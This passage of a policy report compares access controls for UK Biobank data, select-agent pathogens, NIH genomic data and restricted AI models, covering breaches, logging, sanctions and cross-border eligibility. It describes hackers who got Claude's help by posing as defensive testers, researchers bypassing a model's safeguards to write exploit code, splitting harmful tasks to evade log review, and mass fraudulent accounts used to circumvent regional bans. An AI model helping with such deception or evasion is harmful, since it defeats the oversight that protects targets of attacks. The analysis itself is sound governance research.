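UK Biobank has some leverage over institutions that still need it. Collins requires institutions to confirm deletion for every finished project before they can use the reopened platform. A university with ten active projects will probably fill in the forms, but an institution that finished its only study in 2019 and plans no others has little reason to reply.

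Old copies also limit volunteers' ability to withdraw. About 2,000 people have asked to withdraw completely. UK Biobank can remove their records from the platform, but a forgotten download from before they left still includes those records.

### Whether anyone could identify the volunteers

How much harm these leaks could do depends on whether someone can connect a record to a person. Collins told volunteers in March 2026 that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years. UK Biobank leaves out names and other direct identifiers, exact birth dates and rare occupations. It also blurs the faces in brain scans and normally gives a volunteer's location only to the nearest square kilometre, or less precisely in thinly populated areas.

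Rocher and Morley reply that removing names isn't enough, because a combination of ordinary facts about someone's life and health is often unique, even in a dataset that covers only part of the population. They cite the Guardian's test, in which journalists used two easily known facts to identify a volunteer's record in the leaked data.

Two or three facts can be enough to identify a volunteer's record. Suppose the birthdays of 500,000 volunteers are spread evenly over 30 years and half the volunteers are women. Someone who knows a volunteer's sex and month and year of birth can narrow the search to about 700 people. If they also know the date of a hospital visit, and 1 in 2,000 volunteers went to hospital that day, an average of 0.35 other people will fit the description. There is about a 70% chance that the volunteer's record is the only match, in which case the searcher can read every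 other diagnosis in it.

A match is reliable only if the searcher knows that the person joined UK Biobank. By the same arithmetic, if the person never joined, there is still about a 30% chance that some volunteer fits the description by coincidence, in which case the searcher would attribute that volunteer's medical history to the wrong person. A relative or close colleague might know who took part, but someone trying to identify large numbers of volunteers from a stolen file usually wouldn't.

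Collins argues that the Guardian's test was not a failure of UK Biobank's approach, because the volunteer chose to give the journalists specific health information about herself. Her cooperation matters ethically, since it means she wasn't a victim, but it matters much less to what the test shows about the data, because other people could have learned the same kind of facts from conversation or social media. One successful match shows that at least one person can be identified, but not how many of the 500,000 participants are equally exposed.

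The absence of known victims is also limited evidence. The Oversight Committee puts the rate at less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years, but this counts only cases that UK Biobank heard about. An employer or an abusive former partner who found someone's record would be unlikely to report it. The figure does suggest that nobody has publicly exposed volunteers on a large scale.

Genetic data can identify a person in a different way, since only identical twins share a whole genome. UK Biobank considers the practical risk small, because anyone trying to identify a volunteer would need a second, named sample of that person's DNA. It still advises volunteers to be careful about joining other large genetic databases, which could supply that sample.

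The disagreement is partly about what standard to apply. Rocher and Morley cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, under which data are personal if someone could re-identify them with public resources and standard investigative techniques. By that test, a record can need protection even if nobody has ever identified the person in it. UK Biobank emphasizes its clean history, which addresses only the narrower question of past harm.

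UK Biobank has itself become less confident. In March Collins told volunteers that there was no cause for concern. By June the Oversight Committee had concluded that the research on re-identification lacked hard evidence and recommended a new study that would consider rare diseases, people's social media habits and the latest AI models. AI could make it easier to search for matching facts about thousands of people at once. Nobody can recall the old downloads, so they will be exposed to whatever methods exist in ten or twenty years.

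### What leaves an AI service

An approved user of OpenAI's or Anthropic's restricted models can't download the weights, just as UK Biobank's researchers could never download the whole genomes. Getting the weights would require a break-in or help from an insider.

An approved user can keep every answer the model gives. An output check can't block an exploit that an approved tester legitimately needs, and once the tester has saved it, a colleague can run it without access to the model. The tester might also publish it by accident in a folder of code, as researchers using UK Biobank data did with medical records. An API key left in the same folder would also expose the tester's access to the model.

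A borrowed login gives an outsider more than a copied answer does, because the outsider can ask the model new questions. But they have to keep using the account to get more from the model, which gives the company more chances to notice. The two UK Biobank outsiders, by contrast, needed an account only long enough to export some files.

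## Auditing use and responding to breaches

How much a provider notices after admitting a user depends on where the user does the work. A pathogen inspector can open a freezer, and an AI company can read what a user typed, but a custodian whose users have downloaded files mostly has to ask them what they did.

### What each provider can see

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and had 230 registered entities at the end of that year. The share of entities inspected can't be calculated from these figures, because the inspections include visits to applicants and may include repeat visits. Inspectors review a whole facility when its registration comes up for renewal, usually every three years. They may also inspect a new room, a maximum-containment laboratory or the riskiest parts of the work, with or without notice.

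Between visits, the programme relies on what laboratories report. They must keep an inventory, get permission before transferring an agent, and immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release. A laboratory that gives up its registration must document that it has destroyed all its agents or transferred them to another registered entity. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 laboratories did so. Members of the public can report concerns confidentially to the inspectors general of two departments, who have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015.

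UK Biobank has no comparable programme of visits. It relies mainly on institutions' annual declarations, its own comparisons of publications with approved projects, and the platform company's after-the-event download alerts. An institution that doesn't comply with the reporting rules can lose access. UK Biobank calls the declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but institutions make them only once a year. If a student borrows a login in February, the institution may not have to declare it until the following winter.

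NIH asks dbGaP users for a progress report when they renew their access each year, and for a final report when the project closes. It calls a breach of its terms a data management incident. Researchers must notify the data access committee within 24 hours of discovering that someone has shared data without permission, broken into the system or released data by accident. They must send a fuller written account within three business days. These deadlines start only when somebody notices the problem, so they don't help NIH find hidden incidents.

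Publications give NIH some independent evidence of how researchers use its data. In 2009, researchers withdrew a paper on the genetics of addiction because it had appeared before an embargo on the dbGaP data expired. Anyone could compare the publication date with the embargo date. A researcher who gave the same files to a friend would leave no such evidence.

### AI logs, and customers who don't want them

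An AI company that hosts its own model can keep a much fuller record, because every request and answer passes through its servers. Automated classifiers can score each exchange as it happens, then block it or flag it for human review. Investigators can also review an account's stored logs, which is important when a user splits a harmful task into pieces that look innocent.

Anthropic used such evidence to investigate a hacking campaign in September 2025. After noticing suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, it spent about ten days tracing the accounts, banning them and warning the targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had attacked about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were doing defensive tests. They hadn't been vetted for a credentialed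 tier, but an approved tester who turned to crime could make the same claim and have a real employer to support it.

Many business customers don't want an AI company to keep this history. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept prompts and answers sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It offered approved customers zero data retention, which meant it stored none of their prompts or answers. A security firm has good reason to want this, since its prompts may describe flaws that its clients have not yet fixed, and anyone who stole the logs could use those flaws to break into the clients' systems.

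Courts can also demand logs. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times' copyright case. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

A company that keeps no logs can screen each request as it arrives, but it can't review earlier ones. Suppose a user sends one piece of a harmful task each week for ten weeks. A reviewer with 30 days of logs would see at most five of the ten pieces together, and a reviewer with no logs would see only the latest one.

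One compromise is to keep only flagged exchanges for long periods. In 2025 Anthropic kept exchanges flagged as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. This limits how much of an honest customer's work the company holds, but it helps only if the classifiers flag some of the exchanges involved in the misuse. Another compromise is for customers to keep the logs themselves and hand them over if there is an investigation. The company would then depend for its evidence on the organisation under suspicion, as UK Biobank did with the Chinese hospitals.

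### How failures came to light

Before the sale in April 2026, UK Biobank was already paying a contractor to search the internet and the dark web for its data. Neither the contractor's searches nor UK Biobank's other checks found any of the more than 160 listings on Xianyu that mentioned UK Biobank. It learned of the sale only because an unnamed researcher sent an email. An independent risk expert who advised the Oversight Committee thought UK Biobank might never have found out otherwise.

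The expert also cautioned that exposed data is hard to detect reliably. That is true of a private exchange between two researchers, but these listings were on a public website and named UK Biobank. Alibaba later used a keyword search to remove new listings, so a similar search would probably have found the originals. The tip about MUMDATA, the training company, also came from an unnamed researcher.

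A failure at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah lasted much longer. Dugway was a registered entity, subject to federal inspection. It grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories, which used them to develop and test equipment for detecting biological attacks. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that spores from one of these samples could still grow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported in *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) that Dugway had sent live anthrax 575 times, to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world, between 2004 and 2015.

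Nobody is known to have fallen ill. A Defense Department review committee reported in July 2015 that 17 of the 33 batches it tested from Dugway's stock contained live spores. The committee found no single cause. Scientists didn't know enough about how much radiation would reliably kill a large batch, and Dugway's own tests used samples too small to detect a few survivors.

The controls on select agents could not catch this mistake easily, because everyone involved believed the spores were dead. The rules on transferring live anthrax did not apply to dead spores, so laboratories could receive supposedly dead spores without registering. Dugway could have vetted its staff, kept an accurate inventory and followed its own procedure, and still shipped live anthrax.

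The federal programme also had trouble learning from earlier cases. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) looked for incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill pathogens completely. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of ten, and GAO found 11 more. Laboratories didn't have to identify this kind of incident on the programme's reporting form, so staff could receive a report and be unable to find it later. In 2017 new federal rules required laboratories to validate their methods for inactivating select agents and certify the results.

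### Sanctions for laboratories, researchers and institutions

The Federal Select Agent Program has a range of responses when it finds a problem:

| Response | When the programme uses it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | A laboratory has systemic faults and agrees to a dated plan to fix them | Two laboratories had plans, one of them new |
| Suspension of all or part of a registration | A fault endangers public safety, health or agriculture | None |
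| Revocation | A laboratory can't or won't comply, or fails repeatedly | None |
| Referral for investigation and possible fines | Serious non-compliance | One |
| Notification of the FBI | A security problem, theft or loss | 14 |

The corrective plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one normally has 30 days to fix its faults before it risks suspension or revocation. A plan can allow much more time, and one of the two laboratories had started its plan in 2020. The programme can also suspend only part of a registration, so that work can continue in the rest of a building when one room is unsafe. The year's single referral concerned an entity's inventory and records.

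The 14 FBI notifications were less alarming than they sound. Nine concerned lost agents. In one case the laboratory found the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a sample that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. Two concerned agents that laboratories found outside their registered space or not listed in the inventory. The last three involved a trespasser who never entered registered space, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email. A bookkeeping error and a theft can look the same at first, so it makes sense to report both to the FBI.

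The programme treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most registered entities follow the rules. They may well do so, but the figures include only problems that an inspector or a laboratory noticed. Figures like these would have left out hundreds of packages of live anthrax during most of the Dugway shipments.

NIH can suspend or end a dbGaP user's access after a data management incident. This threat is stronger for a researcher who needs new data every year than for one who already has all the data their project requires.

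UK Biobank's main sanction is a ban. After the 2026 sale, it banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals, and ordered Second Xiangya and Tongji to close their other UK Biobank projects. Second Xiangya belongs to Central South University, which has its own approved projects. UK Biobank did not ban the university, but asked it to make sure the hospital complied.

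The Beijing case shows how hard it is to ban the right party. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, although the dataset came from a Shanghai project. By June it had written to the Shanghai hospital, but the Oversight Committee's report mentions no ban there. UK Biobank said it might reconsider the Beijing ban when the investigation ended. A quick ban makes sense while data may still be leaking, but this one applied to a project that may not have been the source.

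UK Biobank also closed its platform to everyone. The closure stopped analyses that were already running, and researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. Almost none of these researchers had anything to do with the sale. But UK Biobank couldn't tell whether other users were exporting records in the same way, and without an output check it couldn't block such exports while leaving the platform fully open.

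### UK Biobank's response, from the tip to reopening

UK Biobank moved quickly in the first few hours. It was much slower to tell its board and its volunteers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | An unnamed researcher reports the sale. Staff log an incident within an hour and a response team meets within the next hour. |
| 15 April | The chief executive, Collins, learns of it at 3:40pm. |
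| 17 April | UK Biobank notifies the data protection regulator. By now it has written to three Chinese institutions and to Alibaba. |
| 20 April | UK Biobank tells the government and asks for help in getting Alibaba to remove the listings. |
| 21 April | The full board learns of the sale at about noon. |
| 23 April | A minister tells the House of Commons. UK Biobank closes the platform and publishes a statement. |
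| 28 April to 1 May | UK Biobank emails about 313,000 volunteers. |
| 1 to 7 May | UK Biobank posts letters to about 112,000 more. |
| 1 June | The board accepts the Oversight Committee's nine recommendations. |
| September | UK Biobank misses its planned date for starting to reopen. |
| 22 October | Collins announces that an outside security company has cleared the platform. Approval from the government and health data bodies is still outstanding. |
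| 16 December | University of Manchester researchers are due to meet UK Biobank staff about the staged reopening. |

The board heard a week after the tip, and the Oversight Committee concluded that executives should have told it sooner. The platform stayed open for nine days, during which other users could have kept exporting records. The committee's report attributes the closure to a government request in one passage, but elsewhere lists it among steps that UK Biobank suggested and officials accepted.

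Going to the government did help get the listings taken down. Alibaba seemed to have removed all of them by the morning after UK Biobank sent ministers the web addresses. A few new listings appeared and soon disappeared too.

Volunteers waited at least two weeks for a personal message. Part of the delay was deliberate, since UK Biobank and the government had agreed that volunteers would not hear before Parliament did. The rest was largely logistical, because UK Biobank's systems couldn't set up an email campaign and start it on the same day, and staff then spread the messages over four days to avoid spam filters and leave time to answer replies. Only 10,000 went out on the first day. Many volunteers therefore learned of the sale from the news, and the committee found that this timing caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

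By 22 May, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it, about 1 in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Earlier news coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 confirmed withdrawals, so the sale did not cause unusually many. This is weak evidence that volunteers were satisfied, because withdrawing wouldn't have deleted any copy that someone else already had.

UK Biobank has since set up a standing committee of the board, which should hear of such incidents within 24 hours. UK Biobank also plans to buy email and postal services so that it can contact every volunteer on the same day. On 3 June Collins (2026) wrote to volunteers again and apologised "unreservedly".

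The review was only partly independent. Its chairman, Bernard Taylor, also chaired UK Biobank's audit and information governance committees. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped manage the response and was one of the executives the reviewers interviewed. However, the committee included outside members, took advice from the independent risk expert and openly criticised the executives.

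The campaign group medConfidential thought the committee's report still left out the most important fact. Its *reply to smc exchange* (2026) asserts that volunteers' NHS data, questionnaires and summaries of genetic data have "all leaked". The public evidence doesn't establish a leak that broad. UK Biobank examined screenshots from one seller and limited datasets from others, none of which shows that every type of data leaked. But UK Biobank can't rule this out, because it can't inspect every copy researchers have made.

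### Whether the platform has reopened

UK Biobank's first estimate of when its platform would reopen was very optimistic. On 23 April it told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. UK Biobank's *A message for researchers*, which followed the June report, promised a detailed timetable by the end of that month. It then aimed to reopen in September. The automated output check has also been delayed. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported that Collins expected it around the end of 2026, but the June report scheduled it for 2027.

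The timetable for reopening the platform depends partly on other organisations. UK Biobank can't reopen it until the public bodies that supply health records are satisfied. These bodies have strong leverage because the platform would be much less useful without their data. The research ethics committee also has some influence. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, UK Biobank must follow its vetting process as a condition of its ethics approval. That approval was due for review in April 2026, and UK Biobank asked for and received a six-month extension.

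When the government told Parliament about the sale, it also promised new guidance on controlling research data (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). In July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which covers how custodians make genomic data available to approved users.

Researchers must also meet conditions, including completing training and submitting annual reports. To compensate for the disruption, Collins extended every project and any computing credits by six months. Caixin reported in November that UK Biobank would review the identities, qualifications and data management ability of researchers and institutions, and would monitor and punish violations more actively.

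It is unclear from the University of Manchester invitation how many researchers had regained access by early December, or whether the promised manual output check had started. UK Biobank had stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to resume in late 2026.

### What revocation can and cannot undo

When an AI company closes an account, neither the user nor anyone who borrowed the login can send the model another request. The company can also tighten the safeguards for every other user at once. But it can't recall answers the user has saved, and when Anthropic banned the hackers in 2025, it could not retrieve what they had stolen.

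UK Biobank and NIH can likewise end a user's right to keep downloaded files, but they can't delete the user's copies. After the ban, UK Biobank required the lead investigator at Second Xiangya to delete the project's data and received confirmation.

Physical samples are somewhat easier to recover. After the Dugway discovery, investigators could use shipping records to find the laboratories that had received anthrax and have them secure or destroy it. But some recipients had passed samples on to other laboratories, and investigators had to trace those too.

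Responding quickly to a breach matters more when users query a model than when they can download a dataset. Suppose someone steals an approved account and gets 50 harmful answers a day from a model. If the company notices and closes the account after three days, the thief has 150 answers, compared with 1,500 after a month. If the thief instead exports a complete dataset on the first day, the custodian loses the same records however soon it notices. A quick response might still stop the thief from selling them or taking anything else.

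## Who is eligible across borders

A rule on foreign access can depend on where an applicant works, their nationality, who controls their employer, or whether the provider can rely on the foreign government to enforce its access agreement. People debating "trusted countries" or "keeping China out" often mix up these four tests, even though each excludes different people.

An Iranian citizen who studies infectious diseases at a public university in Germany passes the tests of location, control and enforcement but may fail the test of nationality. Germany is an ally of both the United States and Britain, and the university is accountable to a German state government. If the researcher leaked data, the provider could complain to a German regulator or sue the university in a German court. Iran, however, has been on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1984.

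A new job or a new owner of the employer can change whether someone is eligible, even if their citizenship stays the same. A German colleague who takes a job in Shanghai now works somewhere that NIH excludes. If a Chinese company buys a biotech firm in Berlin, the staff may lose access to Anthropic's models while working in the same jobs and the same office.

Enforcement is the hardest test to apply because the provider has to guess whether a government will punish a breach and refrain from ordering one. A country's courts might reliably enforce business contracts while its intelligence services can demand a copy of whatever a laboratory holds. Most providers use a list of countries instead of assessing each case.

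### Rules for pathogens and health data

Under US select-agent law, a national of a designated state sponsor of terrorism is a restricted person unless they are also a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. People who act for such a state's government are restricted too. The nationality bar doesn't cover Chinese citizens, because the United States hasn't designated China. An Iranian researcher in Germany could not come to a US laboratory on a temporary visa and work with anthrax, but could apply with a green card. German law governs the researcher's work with anthrax in Germany.

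None of the 18 people whom the FBI restricted in 2024 were covered by the nationality bar. The bar may still have had an effect, because a laboratory that knows the rule has no reason to propose an Iranian visitor.

For health data, NIH bases eligibility on the location of the researcher's institution, not the researcher's citizenship. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), published on 2 April and effective two days later, closed NIH's controlled-access repositories to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. An American at a university in Hong Kong therefore cannot apply for dbGaP data, although a Chinese citizen at a university in Boston still can.

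An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending any remaining projects in those countries (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). Researchers there kept the files they had already downloaded, and because the bar was permanent, NIH had little leverage to make them delete those files.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed revising its wider policy on sharing genomic data and listed the country bar among the recent directives the new policy should be consistent with.

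NIH based its list on a Justice Department rule that limits how Americans may transfer large sets of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern" and to people or companies connected with them. When the rule took effect in April 2025, it covered datasets with genomic data on more than 100 Americans. It applied to foreigners who live mainly in one of the listed countries or work for its government or companies, and to businesses at least 50% owned by such countries or companies. An Iranian citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German university isn't covered on nationality alone.

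Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that the rule exempts much federally funded research from many of its requirements, so that scientists don't face overlapping restrictions from several agencies. The rule therefore matters less for academic research, and for users of NIH data, the agency's own country bar is often more important.

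UK Biobank is much more open. Its volunteers consented to academic and industry researchers around the world using their data on equal terms. But an institution must operate from a country that complies with international regulations and isn't under UK, US or EU sanctions. The Iranian researcher could join a project through the German university, provided the sanctions check found no match for either name.

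China passes UK Biobank's country test, and UK Biobank has encouraged Chinese scientists to apply. In 2019 the head of the UK's Medical Research Council attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage applications. UK Biobank has discussed "certain categories of applicants" with British government advisers on research security.

The Independent's *Half a million UK GP records to become accessible to researchers* cites a Guardian analysis that found that 265 of 1,375 successful applications, about 19%, came from China. The figure counts applications, so it doesn't measure China's share of individual researchers or of downloaded data.

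NHS England planned a stricter test for access to volunteers' GP records. A senior official said access would be limited to countries NHS England approves, based on security and data protection. This comes closer to testing enforcement directly than a sanctions list does, because a country can avoid sanctions and still protect data poorly.

### Rules for AI models

GPT-Rosalind was at first open only to US business customers, so the German university could not have applied. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, although RTÉ reports that some people there use it and Claude through VPNs, which make them appear to be in another country.

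Anthropic had long prohibited use of its services in China and some other unsupported countries, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added an ownership test. An organisation cannot use Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country. This includes any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries.

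Anthropic argues that an authoritarian government can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the company's staff may be unable to resist even if they want to. Such a company's subsidiary in Berlin may follow German law and employ only Germans, but it takes instructions from its parent company.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80% of a laboratory in Berlin. The Chinese company's economic share of the laboratory is 48%, which is below the threshold, but the company controls the laboratory through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which calculation it uses, though its broader wording about control would probably exclude this laboratory either way. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned meets the Justice Department's threshold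 but falls just short of Anthropic's.

An ownership test is also of little use for universities, which usually have no shareholders. A foreign government could fund a research group at a German university, or employ the group's professor part-time, without owning any part of the university.

### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as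 an export to that person's country.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address may show a user's location, but not their nationality. Checking individual passports wouldn't have been enough either, because many companies connect Claude to their own software. If an Indian engineer at a firm in Ohio used a coding tool that sent requests automatically, Anthropic would see only the firm's account. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call the models and check whether foreign staff could use the models indirectly.

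The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were representative, the order did very little to keep this ability from foreigners.

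Within two weeks, Commerce went from excluding people by nationality to accepting foreigners who worked for an employer it trusted. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and institutions were to get the model.

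Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic restored Mythos only to a set of US organisations while it discussed foreign partners with the government. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that Commerce could withdraw access again.

The rules give the Iranian researcher in Germany very different results:

| Rule | What decides eligibility | Result for the researcher |
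|---|---|---|
| US select-agent law, for work in a US laboratory | Nationality and US residence status | Barred without a green card |
| NIH controlled-access data | Where the institution is | Eligible |
| Justice Department bulk-data rule | Residence, employer and ownership | Not covered on nationality alone |
| UK Biobank | The institution's country, and sanctions lists | Eligible unless a list names the researcher or university |
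| GPT-Rosalind at its launch | The customer's country | Ineligible |
| Anthropic's September 2025 terms | Location and ownership | Eligible |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | Nationality | Barred, as were the researcher's German colleagues |

Eligibility only allows the researcher to apply, and each provider's other checks would still follow.

### Allies who had to wait

Several allied governments were unhappy about access to Anthropic's cyber models even before the June order. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the European Commission to secure access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes the complaint that Europe can't claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

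ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's Astra, which ENISA received about a week after release. The export order caused only part of the delay. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, negotiations began in late May, and the two sides spent months arguing over what kind of access ENISA would get. They settled on defensive use only.

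By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. An ally's access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it reportedly did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

Diplomacy may also have influenced who got access. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that three Japanese banks received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, while Anthropic had denied it to EU regulators. Anthropic chose these early partners without a public application process, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the meeting secured the banks' access.

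Smaller countries had less room to negotiate. A Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos. ORF Middle East reported that the minister also warned members not to assume "that we will always have early access to every frontier model". In India, the finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and told banks to share information about threats as they emerged.

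In July the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use these models. The Commission planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI companies should give European organisations access, though the guidance won't oblige companies to admit anyone. It is to set security conditions and list criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as public authorities and power companies.

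The Commission also wants a plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. A hospital or power company that relies on a model for its defence may have stopped maintaining its older tools, so a sudden cut-off could leave it worse off than if it had never had the model. In June, US customers lost Fable and Mythos along with everyone else, so being in a trusted country would not have prevented the loss of access.

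Companies sometimes have practical reasons to start with a few testers. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Parliament Magazine that Anthropic may have wanted the best external testers while limiting bureaucracy and the risk of leaks. Law described the EU's AI Office as "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which had a record of testing models. This supports judging agencies by their competence and security, but a new agency needs access to models before it can build a testing record.

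### The case for and against country bars

Supporters of barring applicants by country worry about what a government could make its researchers do. According to The Independent, Britain's security service MI5 has warned that Chinese intelligence agencies can order Chinese organisations and people to obtain UK data for them. A careful scientist with a legitimate project might receive such an order years after passing every check. UK Biobank can't assess this risk from the scientist's publications or the project's purpose.

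Contracts are also harder to enforce abroad. After the Xianyu listings were discovered, UK Biobank hired a Chinese law firm to pursue them and had to rely heavily on what the Chinese hospitals themselves said had happened. A UK regulator has asked whether someone outside UK Biobank committed a criminal offence, but it will probably struggle to question suspects or search computers in China.

However, UK Biobank credits both the Chinese and British governments with helping to get the listings removed, and the researcher who first reported them was probably in China. A bar on Chinese institutions would have kept these hospitals off the platform, but it would also have excluded some of the people best placed to notice a leak there. And UK Biobank was searching a Chinese marketplace, so finding Chinese sellers doesn't show that institutions elsewhere are more careful.

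Barring researchers by country could greatly harm research. If UK Biobank had applied NIH's list to the applications in the Guardian's analysis, it would have rejected at least the 265 from China. Chinese researchers have used the data to study air pollution and the diagnosis of dementia, and the results can help patients anywhere. The US restrictions cut off many scientists in China from a cancer statistics database they used. Some of them may find other data, but a study that needs a large American sample can't use a Chinese one instead.

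UK Biobank would also have to reconsider what it told its volunteers, who joined on the understanding that foreign and British researchers would have equal access. Some volunteers may prefer a narrower policy. Collins replies to critics that many volunteers have stressed how important it is for researchers to analyse their GP records, and that UK Biobank follows government guidance on who can use its data.

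Nationality is a poor guide to whether a person can be trusted. An Iranian researcher may have left Iran to escape its government. Iranian citizenship passes from father to child and is difficult to renounce, so a bar on Iranian nationals might exclude someone born in Germany who has never visited Iran. It also wouldn't stop an American or a German recruited by a hostile state.

A better argument for considering a person's ties to a country is that Iran's government could threaten the researcher's parents in Tehran, and no German court could protect them. But this risk depends on having relatives there, and it would remain if the researcher became a German citizen. A provider concerned about this would have to ask every applicant about their relatives, which would be intrusive and could easily become a way to exclude people by ethnic origin.

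Denying access to foreign users creates a risk in cybersecurity that health research doesn't have in quite the same form. If a bank in Mumbai can't use a model that finds flaws in its software, its attackers may still be able to use one. Some may steal access, and the Commission notes that open-source models are catching up. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that models like Mythos can help defenders worldwide. A flaw in an international payment system could also hurt customers in the country that withheld the model.

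Many security specialists thought the June order struck the wrong balance. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied experts asked the US government to lift it within a week. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* called the order unworkable because software crosses borders easily and Anthropic depended on foreign employees. Anthropic's decision to shut out its American customers as well supports this claim. The objection is weaker against a nationality bar on a small tier whose members have already shown identity documents than against a sudden bar on a mass-market product.

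### Getting round a regional bar

The best evidence on whether regional bans work comes from ordinary Claude accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, although Anthropic did not offer it commercially in China.

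| Company | Exchanges | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts, some on Anthropic's own service and others through cloud companies. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. MiniMax was still copying Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

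Anthropic traced the companies through internet addresses, account data and other technical evidence, and says that some other companies saw the same activity on their own services. It matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. It hasn't published the account data that would let others check the conclusion.

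If Anthropic is right, a determined company could get around its regional bar on a very large scale. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it blocked or how many users it missed, so the bar's failure rate can't be calculated. The bar probably stopped some people who weren't willing to pay a reseller, and it forced the others to use accounts that Anthropic could close.

Copying a model also leaves more evidence than most other misuse. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of similar prompts concentrated on a few abilities. Someone in a barred country who wants help with one cyberattack might need only one account and a few dozen requests, which would be much harder to distinguish from normal use.

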